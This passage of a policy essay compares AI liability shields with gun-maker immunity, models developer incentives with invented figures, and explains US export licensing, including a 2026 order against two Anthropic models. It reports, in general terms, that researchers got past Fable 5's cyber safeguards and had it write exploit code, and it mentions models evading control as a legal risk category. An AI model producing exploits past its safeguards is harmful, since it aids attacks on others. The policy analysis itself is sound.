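| Which harm it covers | Criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun, however small the harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from certain weapons or autonomous conduct | A third party's unlawful conduct, however small the harm | Errors in professional services |
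| What the company must do | Hold a federal licence, if its business needs one | Publish a protocol and a report, or accept European or federal terms | Nothing | Publish documents about the model and keep them up to date |
| What removes protection | Six exceptions, including a knowing breach of a gun-sales law | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly | Not specified | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud |
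| Who checks the product | Nobody, for the purposes of the shield | Nobody, unless the developer chooses European or federal terms | Nobody | Nobody |
| Where it applies | Every state and federal court | Claims under Illinois law | Every state | Every state |
| Status | Law since 2005 | Back in the Assignments Committee, with no vote | Advice to Congress | In a Senate committee |

SB 3444 would deny protection to a reckless AI developer, whereas PLCAA can still protect a reckless gun maker. But SB 3444 has no equivalent of PLCAA's exceptions for defective products and lawbreaking. A victim's family could show that a cheap filter would have prevented a massacre and still lose because the developer had been careless rather than reckless.

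### Duties that a shield could require

A legislature could make a liability shield conditional on requirements that already exist in state law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "essentially a national framework". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law allow only 72 hours for reporting. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

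These laws mainly address catastrophes. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model acting without human supervision, or a model evading control. Developers must alert the police or another authority within 24 hours if a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death, but one customer's violent conversations do not count as a critical incident. The Illinois law therefore would not have required OpenAI to call the police about Van Rootselaar.

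Congress would make a bad trade if it tied these duties to the White House's proposal, because developers would gain protection from suits over ordinary shootings in exchange for precautions against pandemics and runaway models. A shield conditioned on these duties should cover only the risks they address.

The EU imposes similar duties without offering immunity in return. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

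European victims will soon find it easier to sue too. Member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Judges can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because someone else's act contributed to the harm, which is close to the opposite of PLCAA's rule for gun designs. But the victim must still show harm and causation, and the directive's preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product, so European courts may face the same dispute over a chatbot's words as the American judge did in *Garcia*.

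### The case for a shield

Supporters of a shield can argue that the criminal chose to commit the crime. This is a good argument against holding a developer liable merely because a murderer used its chatbot. But the law has long held two people responsible for one harm, such as a burglar and a landlord who ignored a broken lock. The argument also fails for much of what SB 3444 covers, because when a model does serious harm without meaningful human intervention, there may be no criminal to blame.

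A better argument for a shield is that it would make costs more predictable. A developer that serves the whole country faces juries in 50 states, which may disagree about whether it owed a duty or whether its model was defective. A state shield would hardly help, because Illinois cannot change California's negligence law, and the Tumbler Ridge victims sued in San Francisco. Congress could solve the problem without abolishing liability. A cap on damages or a clear list of required safeguards would also make costs more predictable.

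Some evidence supports the fear that liability will discourage innovation. In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of medical implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices, because suppliers no longer wanted to sell materials for implants. In 1998, Congress passed a law to protect such suppliers.

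A general-purpose model is a bit like Teflon: its developer sells it for thousands of uses and earns very little from most of them. But DuPont could stop selling Teflon for jaw implants without losing much, and it had no way to monitor the surgeons. The developer of a hosted model can monitor how it is used, and can't abandon its whole business so easily. Developers would more likely respond to liability by refusing to let their models discuss drugs, guns or chemistry at all. If a chatbot saves a patient's life by helping a nurse spot a dangerous combination of medicines, the developer earns only part of a monthly subscription. A company that pays for all the harm its model does but receives little of the benefit may well become too cautious. This is a real drawback of strict liability, but a weaker objection to negligence, because a jury can consider what users would have lost if the developer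 had been more careful.

Lawsuits are also an expensive way to make products safer. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that buyers and regulators already push the makers of widely sold products towards safety, so the extra safety from lawsuits may not be worth the legal fees. Their argument is persuasive when a chatbot gives its users bad tax advice, since they can switch to another. But a gunman's victims did not choose the chatbot he used, so they cannot put pressure on its developer by switching.

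### The case against

Bystanders also usually have nobody else worth suing, because the attacker is dead, in prison or poor. A developer, unlike a victim's family, can spread the cost across its customers. Remington's insurers paid $73 million over the Sandy Hook shooting. A company with 50 million subscribers could raise the same sum with a one-time charge of $1.46 each.

Developers of hosted models also keep control of them after the sale, so liability can influence more of what they do. They can change a filter within a day in response to something a user typed. A shield would weaken their incentive to make such changes, particularly one like SB 3444, whose conditions mostly apply at release.

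Lawsuits also reveal what companies knew, as the Remington and Tumbler Ridge cases have shown. A shield that ends suits early would prevent most of these disclosures. The documents that developers publish under the new state laws are only a partial substitute, because the developers write them.

### A developer chooses a safeguard

Numbers make the deterrence argument easier to judge. Suppose that without safeguards, a model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone cause $5 billion of harm, for an expected harm of $50 million a year. A filter costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.4%, reducing the expected harm to $20 million. Adding human reviewers costs another $25 million and cuts the chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm to $10 million.

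At these invented prices, the filter is worth buying because it prevents $30 million of harm for $10 million, but the reviewers are not, because they prevent a further $10 million of harm for $25 million. Suppose also that the developer can pay any damages in full, that courts make no mistakes and that there are no legal fees. A court would then find the developer negligent only if it had no filter. The table shows what the developer expects to spend each year on safeguards and damages combined.

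| Safeguard | Expected harm | Cost under negligence | Cost under strict liability | Cost under a full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Filter | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Filter and reviewers | $10 million | $35 million | $45 million | $35 million |

The developer buys the filter under either negligence or strict liability, but buys nothing under a full shield. Even with the filter, $20 million of expected harm remains each year. The developer pays for that harm under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence.

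Whether a conditional shield reduces harm depends on what it requires. If the developer can earn immunity by publishing a protocol and a report for $1 million, it will do that and skip the filter, as long as no court would call this reckless, and the expected harm will stay at $50 million. If immunity depends on the filter itself, the developer will compare the filter's $10 million cost with the $50 million in expected harm and install it. Requiring developers to do something in return for protection, which is the usual defence of these bills, therefore doesn't ensure that the expected harm falls.

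A negligence rule looks worse if victims often cannot prove carelessness, which is likely when the developer holds most of the evidence. If only one victim in ten can prove it, skipping the filter costs the developer $5 million instead of $50 million, so it won't spend $10 million on the filter. Under strict liability, victims must still prove causation but not carelessness. Strict liability also encourages precautions that outsiders haven't thought of. Suppose an engineer at the developer knows of a $3 million change that would prevent another $8 million of expected harm. A court can't find the developer negligent for omitting a precaution that only its own engineers know about, but under strict liability the developer would save money by adopting it.

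### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Everything above assumes that the developer can pay the damages it owes. If the same developer has only $1.5 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so going without the filter costs it an expected $15 million a year (1% of $1.5 billion). Under strict liability, installing the filter costs $10 million plus a 0.4% chance of losing everything, for an expected total of $16 million, so the developer leaves it out. Under negligence, the developer still installs the filter, because spending $10 million removes the whole $15 million expected loss. With assets of $800 million, it would skip the filter under either rule, since its expected loss without one would be only $8 million.

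Shavell (1986) called this the judgment-proof problem. It gives negligence a modest advantage that supporters of strict liability sometimes overlook. Compulsory insurance could help. If the $1.5 billion developer had to insure the full $5 billion, and its insurer charged a premium equal to the expected harm, it would pay $50 million without the filter and $30 million with it, including the cost of the filter. This works only if the insurer can tell a good filter from a bad one and has enough money to cover the loss. A rich company can also recreate the problem by putting a risky model in a poorly funded subsidiary. The AI LEAD Act would partly remedy this by letting victims of an insolvent developer sue the business that deployed its model.

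The largest developers could pay $5 billion, but not the full cost of a pandemic. Suppose a developer with $500 billion of assets runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million, because it cannot pay more than its assets. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but the threat of lawsuits would not make the developer buy it under either rule. Its managers might buy it anyway, because a pandemic would affect them too.

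Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took, even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless. Weil would also apply strict liability to advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with dynamite.

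The punitive damages needed to make a developer bear the full risk could be enormous. In the pandemic example, the developer would never pay for $950 million of the expected harm each year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1% chance each year of causing a minor accident that does $10 million of damage. After such an accident, a court would have to add about $95 billion to the award, or 9,500 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards can constitutionally exceed about nine times the compensation. In 2007 it held that juries may not use punitive awards to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which would include the potential victims of a pandemic that never happened.

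A statute might solve some of these problems, but the jury would still have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. If the true annual risk were 1 in 100,000, the right award in this example would be $9.5 billion instead of $95 billion, and honest experts could easily disagree by that much. The threat of such an award would also do little to deter managers who thought the risk was zero, at least until a court had made one of their competitors pay. Weil's diagnosis seems right, but American courts are unlikely to adopt the full remedy. Ramakrishnan's preference for checks by government institutions or neutral experts looks more practical for the largest risks, because it does not depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards.

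Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation tends to work better than liability where a company could not pay for the harm it might do, and that liability tends to work better where the company understands the risk better than officials do. Both conditions hold for the most advanced models. This is a reason to use regulation and liability together, as Illinois now does, and to be suspicious of any law that gives up liability in return for a few published documents.

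It also suggests that a limit on liability would do the least harm if it were set near the most that a developer and its insurers could ever pay. The shield in SB 3444 would begin at $1 billion of damage, or 100 serious injuries. For a company worth $500 billion, $1 billion is 0.2% of its value. The shield would therefore cover a wide range of disasters that the richest developers could easily pay for, and in those cases the prospect of paying might have persuaded them to buy the filter.

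## How does arms export licensing work?

Damages do little good if a disaster costs more than anyone can pay. Governments also control weapons before any harm occurs, by deciding who may receive them. In the United States, two departments make these decisions. Each has its own list of controlled items, but some of their strongest powers apply to items on neither list.

### The two lists

The State Department's US Munitions List covers items that have a military function or give a critical military or intelligence advantage. According to Global Sanctions' *US shifts most firearm suppressors from ITAR to EAR control* (2026), companies that export these items must register with the department and need a licence for most destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs a separate system for items on its Commerce Control List, which covers less sensitive military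 items and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). Whether an export on this list needs a licence depends on the item, the country and the buyer.

The Commerce Department's export rules generally cover items that the State Department's rules do not, unless another agency alone regulates them (State Department, 2025). Commerce's rules therefore apply even to an office chair, although a company can ship one to most of the world without a license.

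Which US department licenses a rifle's export can depend on the rifle's firing mechanism. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* put fully automatic firearms of up to .50 calibre on the munitions list, while most semi-automatic rifles moved to the Commerce Department's list in March 2020. The State Department (2026) also removed suppressors (devices that muffle gunshots) for non-automatic and semi-automatic guns from its list, effective 20 November, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a matching rule to control them. Global Sanctions points out that items moved in this way require less paperwork but are still controlled.

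### One application, step by step

Suppose a company in Connecticut wants to sell a jig grinder to a maker of aircraft parts in Malaysia. A jig grinder is a machine tool that finishes holes in metal to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. That precision is useful for making jet engines, and also missiles and the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

The company first has to classify the machine by finding its entry on the Commerce list. A grinder's entry depends mainly on how many axes can move together and whether the machine can return to the same position within 1.1 thousandths of a millimetre. If the company isn't sure, it can ask BIS for an official classification. BIS's *Part 750* sets a 14-day deadline for the answer.

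Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination. Each entry lists the reasons for control, here mainly national security and nuclear weapons, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. The grinder can go to Germany without a licence but not to Malaysia. Smugglers exploit such differences. One group shipped a jig grinder to Latvia, where it could go without a licence, intending to send it on to Russia. Latvian officials seized it, and BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* records that one man was sentenced in November 2024 to 33 months in prison for conspiring to launder money in the case.

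The company must also check the buyer against the Entity List, which names companies and organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A listed company can get around this by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS sometimes considers the buyer's customers too. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

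The application must state the end use, and the buyer may have to sign an end-use certificate. A BIS licence for making airliner parts does not cover making missile parts on the same machine.

BIS then has nine days to approve the application, return it, warn the applicant that it plans to refuse, or send the application to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application, and Energy would be particularly interested in this one because of the centrifuges. Each department has 30 days to object and must give reasons and a legal basis. If a department doesn't respond in time, BIS assumes it has no objection. If the departments disagree, a committee chair decides, and a department that disputes the decision can appeal to two higher bodies in turn and then to the President. The process should take at most 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for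 information or checking the buyer. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days, two days longer than in 2024. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also found that processing had slowed.

If BIS intends to refuse a license, it must tell the company which law it relies on and whether any changes to the application could get it approved. It gives its specific reasons only as far as national security allows. The company has 20 days to respond and can later appeal.

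A licence normally lasts four years. It may carry conditions, such as keeping the machine in one factory, and the exporter must send these in writing to whoever has to obey them. BIS can revoke a licence without notice, even while the goods are at sea, and a false statement in the application voids the licence from the start. In the 2025 fiscal year BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, but only 54 took place before shipment. Officials therefore decide almost every application from documents and intelligence, without visiting the buyer.

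Where a licence is required, officials may grant many or few. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones.

### Controls that work without a list

A list can't name every useful item, so the rules also include catch-all controls, which depend on what the exporter knows. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence to send anything covered by Commerce's rules to Russia or Belarus if the exporter knows the item is for military use there. For China and four other countries, the regulation covers only a set list of items.

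"Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. If a truck parts dealer receives an order from a Russian address, notices that the delivery point is an army depot and decides not to ask about it, the dealer needs a licence. Export officials don't have to show that the dealer meant to help the army, which a court would usually also consider in an aiding and abetting case. But the dealer must have reason to suspect something about this particular order, and not just know that some truck parts end up with armies.

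BIS can require Americans to get a licence for work they do anywhere in the world, even when no item is involved, if they know the work will support certain military or weapons programmes.

In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells an individual company that it now needs a licence for specified transactions because they pose an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion to military use. The letter removes any argument about what the company knew. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. It can be given orally if a signed version follows within two working days.

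BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes the effect of one such letter. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, sold SMIC tools worth about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020, mostly without needing a licence. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent the company a letter requiring a licence for many sales to SMIC, including sales of machines called ion implanters. The company had been planning since the spring to finish some of these machines in South Korea and ship them to China from there. The day after the letter, a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

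In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. The listing bound every exporter and covered every item under Commerce's rules, whereas the earlier letter had bound only the company that received it. Applied Materials had sought more than 1,100 licences, so it knew the system well, but it did not get licences for the Korean shipments. BIS charged it with 56 violations, nearly all of them after the listing. The company agreed to pay $252 million, which BIS (2026) described as twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. Applied Materials (2026) said it had misunderstood how the rules applied.

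Tying the penalty to the value of the goods makes a large difference here. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, puts the ordinary maximum civil fine at about $374,000 per violation, or only $21 million for all 56 violations. Serious offenders can also go to prison for up to 20 years. Finishing a product abroad often doesn't avoid the rules, because they can also cover foreign-made products that use American technology. BIS announced that the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over foreign-made sensors and car software that went to Huawei.

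Letters let BIS act quickly, before officials have worked out a general rule. But they bypass most of the checks in the ordinary process. BIS can restrict a billion-dollar trade by letter, even though three departments and several committees may debate the export of a single grinder. A letter may also be unfair to the company that receives it, because competitors can keep selling until BIS sends them letters too or changes the published rules.

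### Exports that never leave the country

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. If the Connecticut company shows the grinder's controlled design drawings to a Malaysian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as sending them to Malaysia. A conversation or a factory tour can also count as a release. The definition covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, which computers run. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees.

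The two departments treat people with more than one nationality differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that Commerce looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while State looks at every citizenship the person holds or has held. If an engineer was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, Commerce therefore treats her as Canadian, while State treats showing her technical data about a missile as an export to Iran as well as Canada.

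### Shared lists and the Arms Trade Treaty

Much of the Commerce list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Members include the United States, most of Europe, India and Russia, but not China. The lists have no legal force until a member writes them into its national law, and each member makes its own licensing decisions.

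Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement meet every year to revise its lists. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports fairly technical changes, such as new wording on lasers and parachutes and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer matter militarily. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that members decide by consensus, so Russia can block any change. The United States and several allies have partly worked around this by adopting similar national controls without waiting for the group, as they did for quantum computers in 2024.

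Wassenaar mostly determines which items need a licence. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets out when a government must refuse one. The treaty covers conventional arms from tanks to rifles, and their ammunition and parts. Article 6 bans a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or another treaty obligation. It also bans a transfer if the government knows, when approving it, that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

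If Article 6 doesn't prohibit the export, Article 7 requires the exporting government to assess whether the arms could undermine peace, or help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. The government must then consider measures that could reduce those risks, such as assurances from the buyer. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export. The treaty doesn't define "overriding", so governments that want to approve a sale can interpret the word in their favour.

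British law has a similar test. In 2019 the Court of Appeal held that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, because they had not reached a view on whether earlier air strikes broke the laws of war. Ministers made that assessment in 2020, concluded that the possible violations were isolated incidents, and resumed granting licences. The test required ministers to give reasons but did not stop the sales for long. Control Arms' *Activity Report 2025* (2026) says that the campaign group raised Articles 6 and 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty directly with seven governments in 2025. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 it said it did not intend to.

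### A rifle, a machine tool and a piece of software

Licensing works best when officials can describe an item precisely and find it again later. It also covers software, including software for designing computer chips. In 2025 Cadence, which makes such software, agreed to pay $95 million for exporting chip-design software and hardware to listed organisations in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said these organisations were critical to modernising the country's nuclear weapons.

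| | Fully automatic rifle | Jig grinder | Chip-design software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses it | State Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| What puts it on a list | How it fires | How precisely it moves | What it can design |
| Civilian uses | Very few | Engines, moulds and precision parts | Almost all electronics |
| Does a licence limit the quantity? | Yes | Yes | No |
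| What an inspector can check later | Serial numbers | Whether the machine is in the factory, and what it is making | Records of use, if the buyer keeps honest ones |
| Does the Arms Trade Treaty cover it? | Yes | No | No |

The row on quantity comes partly from *Part 750*, which limits the number and value of physical goods on a licence but exempts software and technology. A limit on copies would be hard to enforce because a buyer can make another in seconds, so control of software depends almost entirely on choosing the right recipient. The grinder is in between, because it has many innocent uses but weighs several tonnes and needs spare parts. An inspector who visits the factory can at least see whether it is still there.

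### The trouble with intrusion software

Wassenaar's members learned how hard it is to list software by function when they tried to control spyware. From 2011, researchers and journalists reported that governments, including Bahrain's, were using European spyware against dissidents. In December 2013, the members added tools for "intrusion software" to the dual-use list. They defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

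The drafters left intrusion software itself off the control list because they did not want to make it an offence for, say, a dissident to fly abroad with a phone infected with spyware. They instead controlled the systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it.

Security researchers objected that their work fits the same description. Companies pay testers to break into their networks and report the weak points. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. If she explains the program to the phone's maker in another country, she may be exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

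In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a licence for these exports to every country except Canada. Google warned that it might need thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of licences. Under the rule on deemed exports, an American engineer might also have needed a licence to discuss an urgent flaw with a foreign colleague at the next desk. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest it usually sponsored in Tokyo, citing the complexity of the new controls.

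BIS never put its proposal into force. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members, who agreed on little in 2016 but narrowed the control in December 2017. They limited part of it to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing. It lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without a licence, unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use them to break into a system without its owner's permission. Stricter limits apply to exports to many foreign governments.

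BIS ended up relying on the user and the purpose, because it couldn't distinguish attack from defence by a program's function. Officials can infer something about what a grinder's owner could make from its precision, but a program's ability to get past a phone's protections gives them little evidence of whether its owner is a thief or works for the phone's maker. The listing still had some use. In 2016 Italy revoked the blanket export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company, which then had to ask permission for each sale outside Europe.

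### Does a licence protect the exporter from lawsuits?

An export licence generally doesn't protect the exporter from private suits. *Part 750* makes the exporter responsible for using the licence properly and contains no such protection. Congress did include protection from liability in the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions, which covers what people do in good faith in reliance on that law.

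An export licence may not protect a company from liability in court. In 2019 WhatsApp sued the Israeli company NSO Group in California for using WhatsApp's servers to put spyware on about 1,400 phones. NSO told the court that Israel's defence ministry licensed its exports, and it claimed immunity because its customers were governments. An appeals court rejected the immunity claim in 2021 because NSO is a private company. In 2024 the trial judge found NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $440,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation.

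WhatsApp's case against NSO is a limited precedent for arms makers, because WhatsApp sued over what NSO itself had done to its servers. A rifle maker whose customer shot somebody would have further defences. But a licence wouldn't protect the rifle maker from liability either, for much the same reason. Licensing officials consider whether a sale would damage national security or foreign policy, and don't usually decide whether the exporter took enough care to protect bystanders. They also permit the sale rather than order it, and the Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in the Fluor case over the Bagram bombing. A licence might still help an exporter show that it acted reasonably, since courts often accept compliance with regulations as some evidence of care.

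If a government pays for an export as well as permitting it, courts may refuse to hear a suit against the manufacturer. In 2003 an Israeli army bulldozer killed Rachel Corrie, an American protester, in Gaza. Her parents and several Palestinian families sued the manufacturer, Caterpillar, for selling bulldozers that it allegedly knew the army would use unlawfully. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2007. The US government had paid for the bulldozers as military aid, and the judges thought they could not hold Caterpillar liable without passing judgement on that foreign policy decision. They did not hold that an ordinary export licence would have the same effect.

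Exporting without a required licence could leave a gun company much more exposed to lawsuits. A victim could argue that knowingly doing so satisfies PLCAA's predicate exception, and the Senate's 2026 draft would still allow that argument.

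## Can export licensing cover an AI model?

Export law can cover an AI model's weights fairly easily, because weights are a file that one company can send to another. A hosted model is harder to cover because its weights stay on the developer's computers while people all over the world use it, and lawyers disagree about whether the developer has exported anything. The US government published a rule on weights in January 2025 and dropped it before most companies had to comply. In June 2026 it restricted two hosted models by sending their developer a letter, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

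### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a rule on advanced chips and AI models, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It added entry 4E091, for model weights, to Commerce's control list. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, though 30,000 of them working together could finish in under six weeks.

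Exporting such weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the main exception let companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, such as Japan, Norway and Taiwan, receive the weights if they stored them in a facility that met standards for computer security and staff vetting. For companies based anywhere else, BIS would presume that a licence should be refused. So an American developer could have put its best model in a Norwegian company's secure data centre without a licence, but would probably have been refused one for a Brazilian company's equally secure data centre.

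The rule exempted open-weight models of any size and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting a closed model would achieve little if anyone could download a stronger one. The rule's coverage would therefore have narrowed as open-weight models improved, even if BIS never changed the threshold. When the rule came out, King & Spalding knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

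The BIS rule also covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad on chips made with American technology, including weights altered by fine-tuning. It did not cover ordinary use of a hosted model, because the user never receives the weights. A customer in Brazil could have kept sending questions to a model running in Virginia.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, President Trump's officials at BIS announced on 13 May that they were rescinding the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". BIS never enforced the entry for weights, and had no replacement when it wanted to restrict a particular model a year later.

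### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports in general terms that Fable identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

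On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to give any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned clients that a model can be hidden inside other software. For example, a sales tool that automatically picks the newest model could send a foreign employee's question to a controlled one without anyone choosing to.

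The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A developer could hardly test or repair a model if even a modest share of its engineers suddenly had to stop using it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most of these companies' engineers out of their own best models. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the rules on deemed exports don't cover.

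Commerce partly relented on 26 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and attached a list. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use Mythos. Fable remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos first, although it had fewer safeguards, makes sense in export terms because officials could review a list of its users, while a Fable user could be anybody.

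On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reports that more than 99% of the time the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. An older model answers the requests that the classifier blocks.

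Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It will let officials test new models and their safeguards before a broad release, if the models significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It will quickly report serious bypasses of safeguards and share its intelligence on threats before publishing it. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work with other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing. The announcement sets no penalty for breaking these commitments, whereas an exporter that breaks a condition of a BIS licence breaks the law. If Anthropic broke a commitment, the government would be more likely to send another letter than to impose a legal penalty.

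### Was the bypass serious?

Officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of how the order came about. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials say Anthropic dismissed a serious warning. They say they had told the company that this release would be the first test of President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI security. Amazon and five other companies then found a workaround that, according to the officials, unlocked all of Mythos's cyber abilities. The officials say Anthropic could have avoided export controls by taking the problem more seriously.

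People close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. They said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Politico reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. These accounts can both be true, since a company can be willing to fix a flaw but refuse to withdraw a product before seeing the evidence.

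Anthropic and the officials cannot both be right about the flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic is not neutral, but outsiders with access to those models and Amazon's report could check its claims about them. The officials' anonymous account is much harder to check.

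Officials may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That fear would make the order easier to understand, but the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

Others suspected that the order came from a grudge, because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the government was targeting the company, and suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by publicly explaining the threat. Commerce lifted the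 order quickly, which counts a little against this theory but is also what one would expect if officials mainly wanted Anthropic to be more cooperative.

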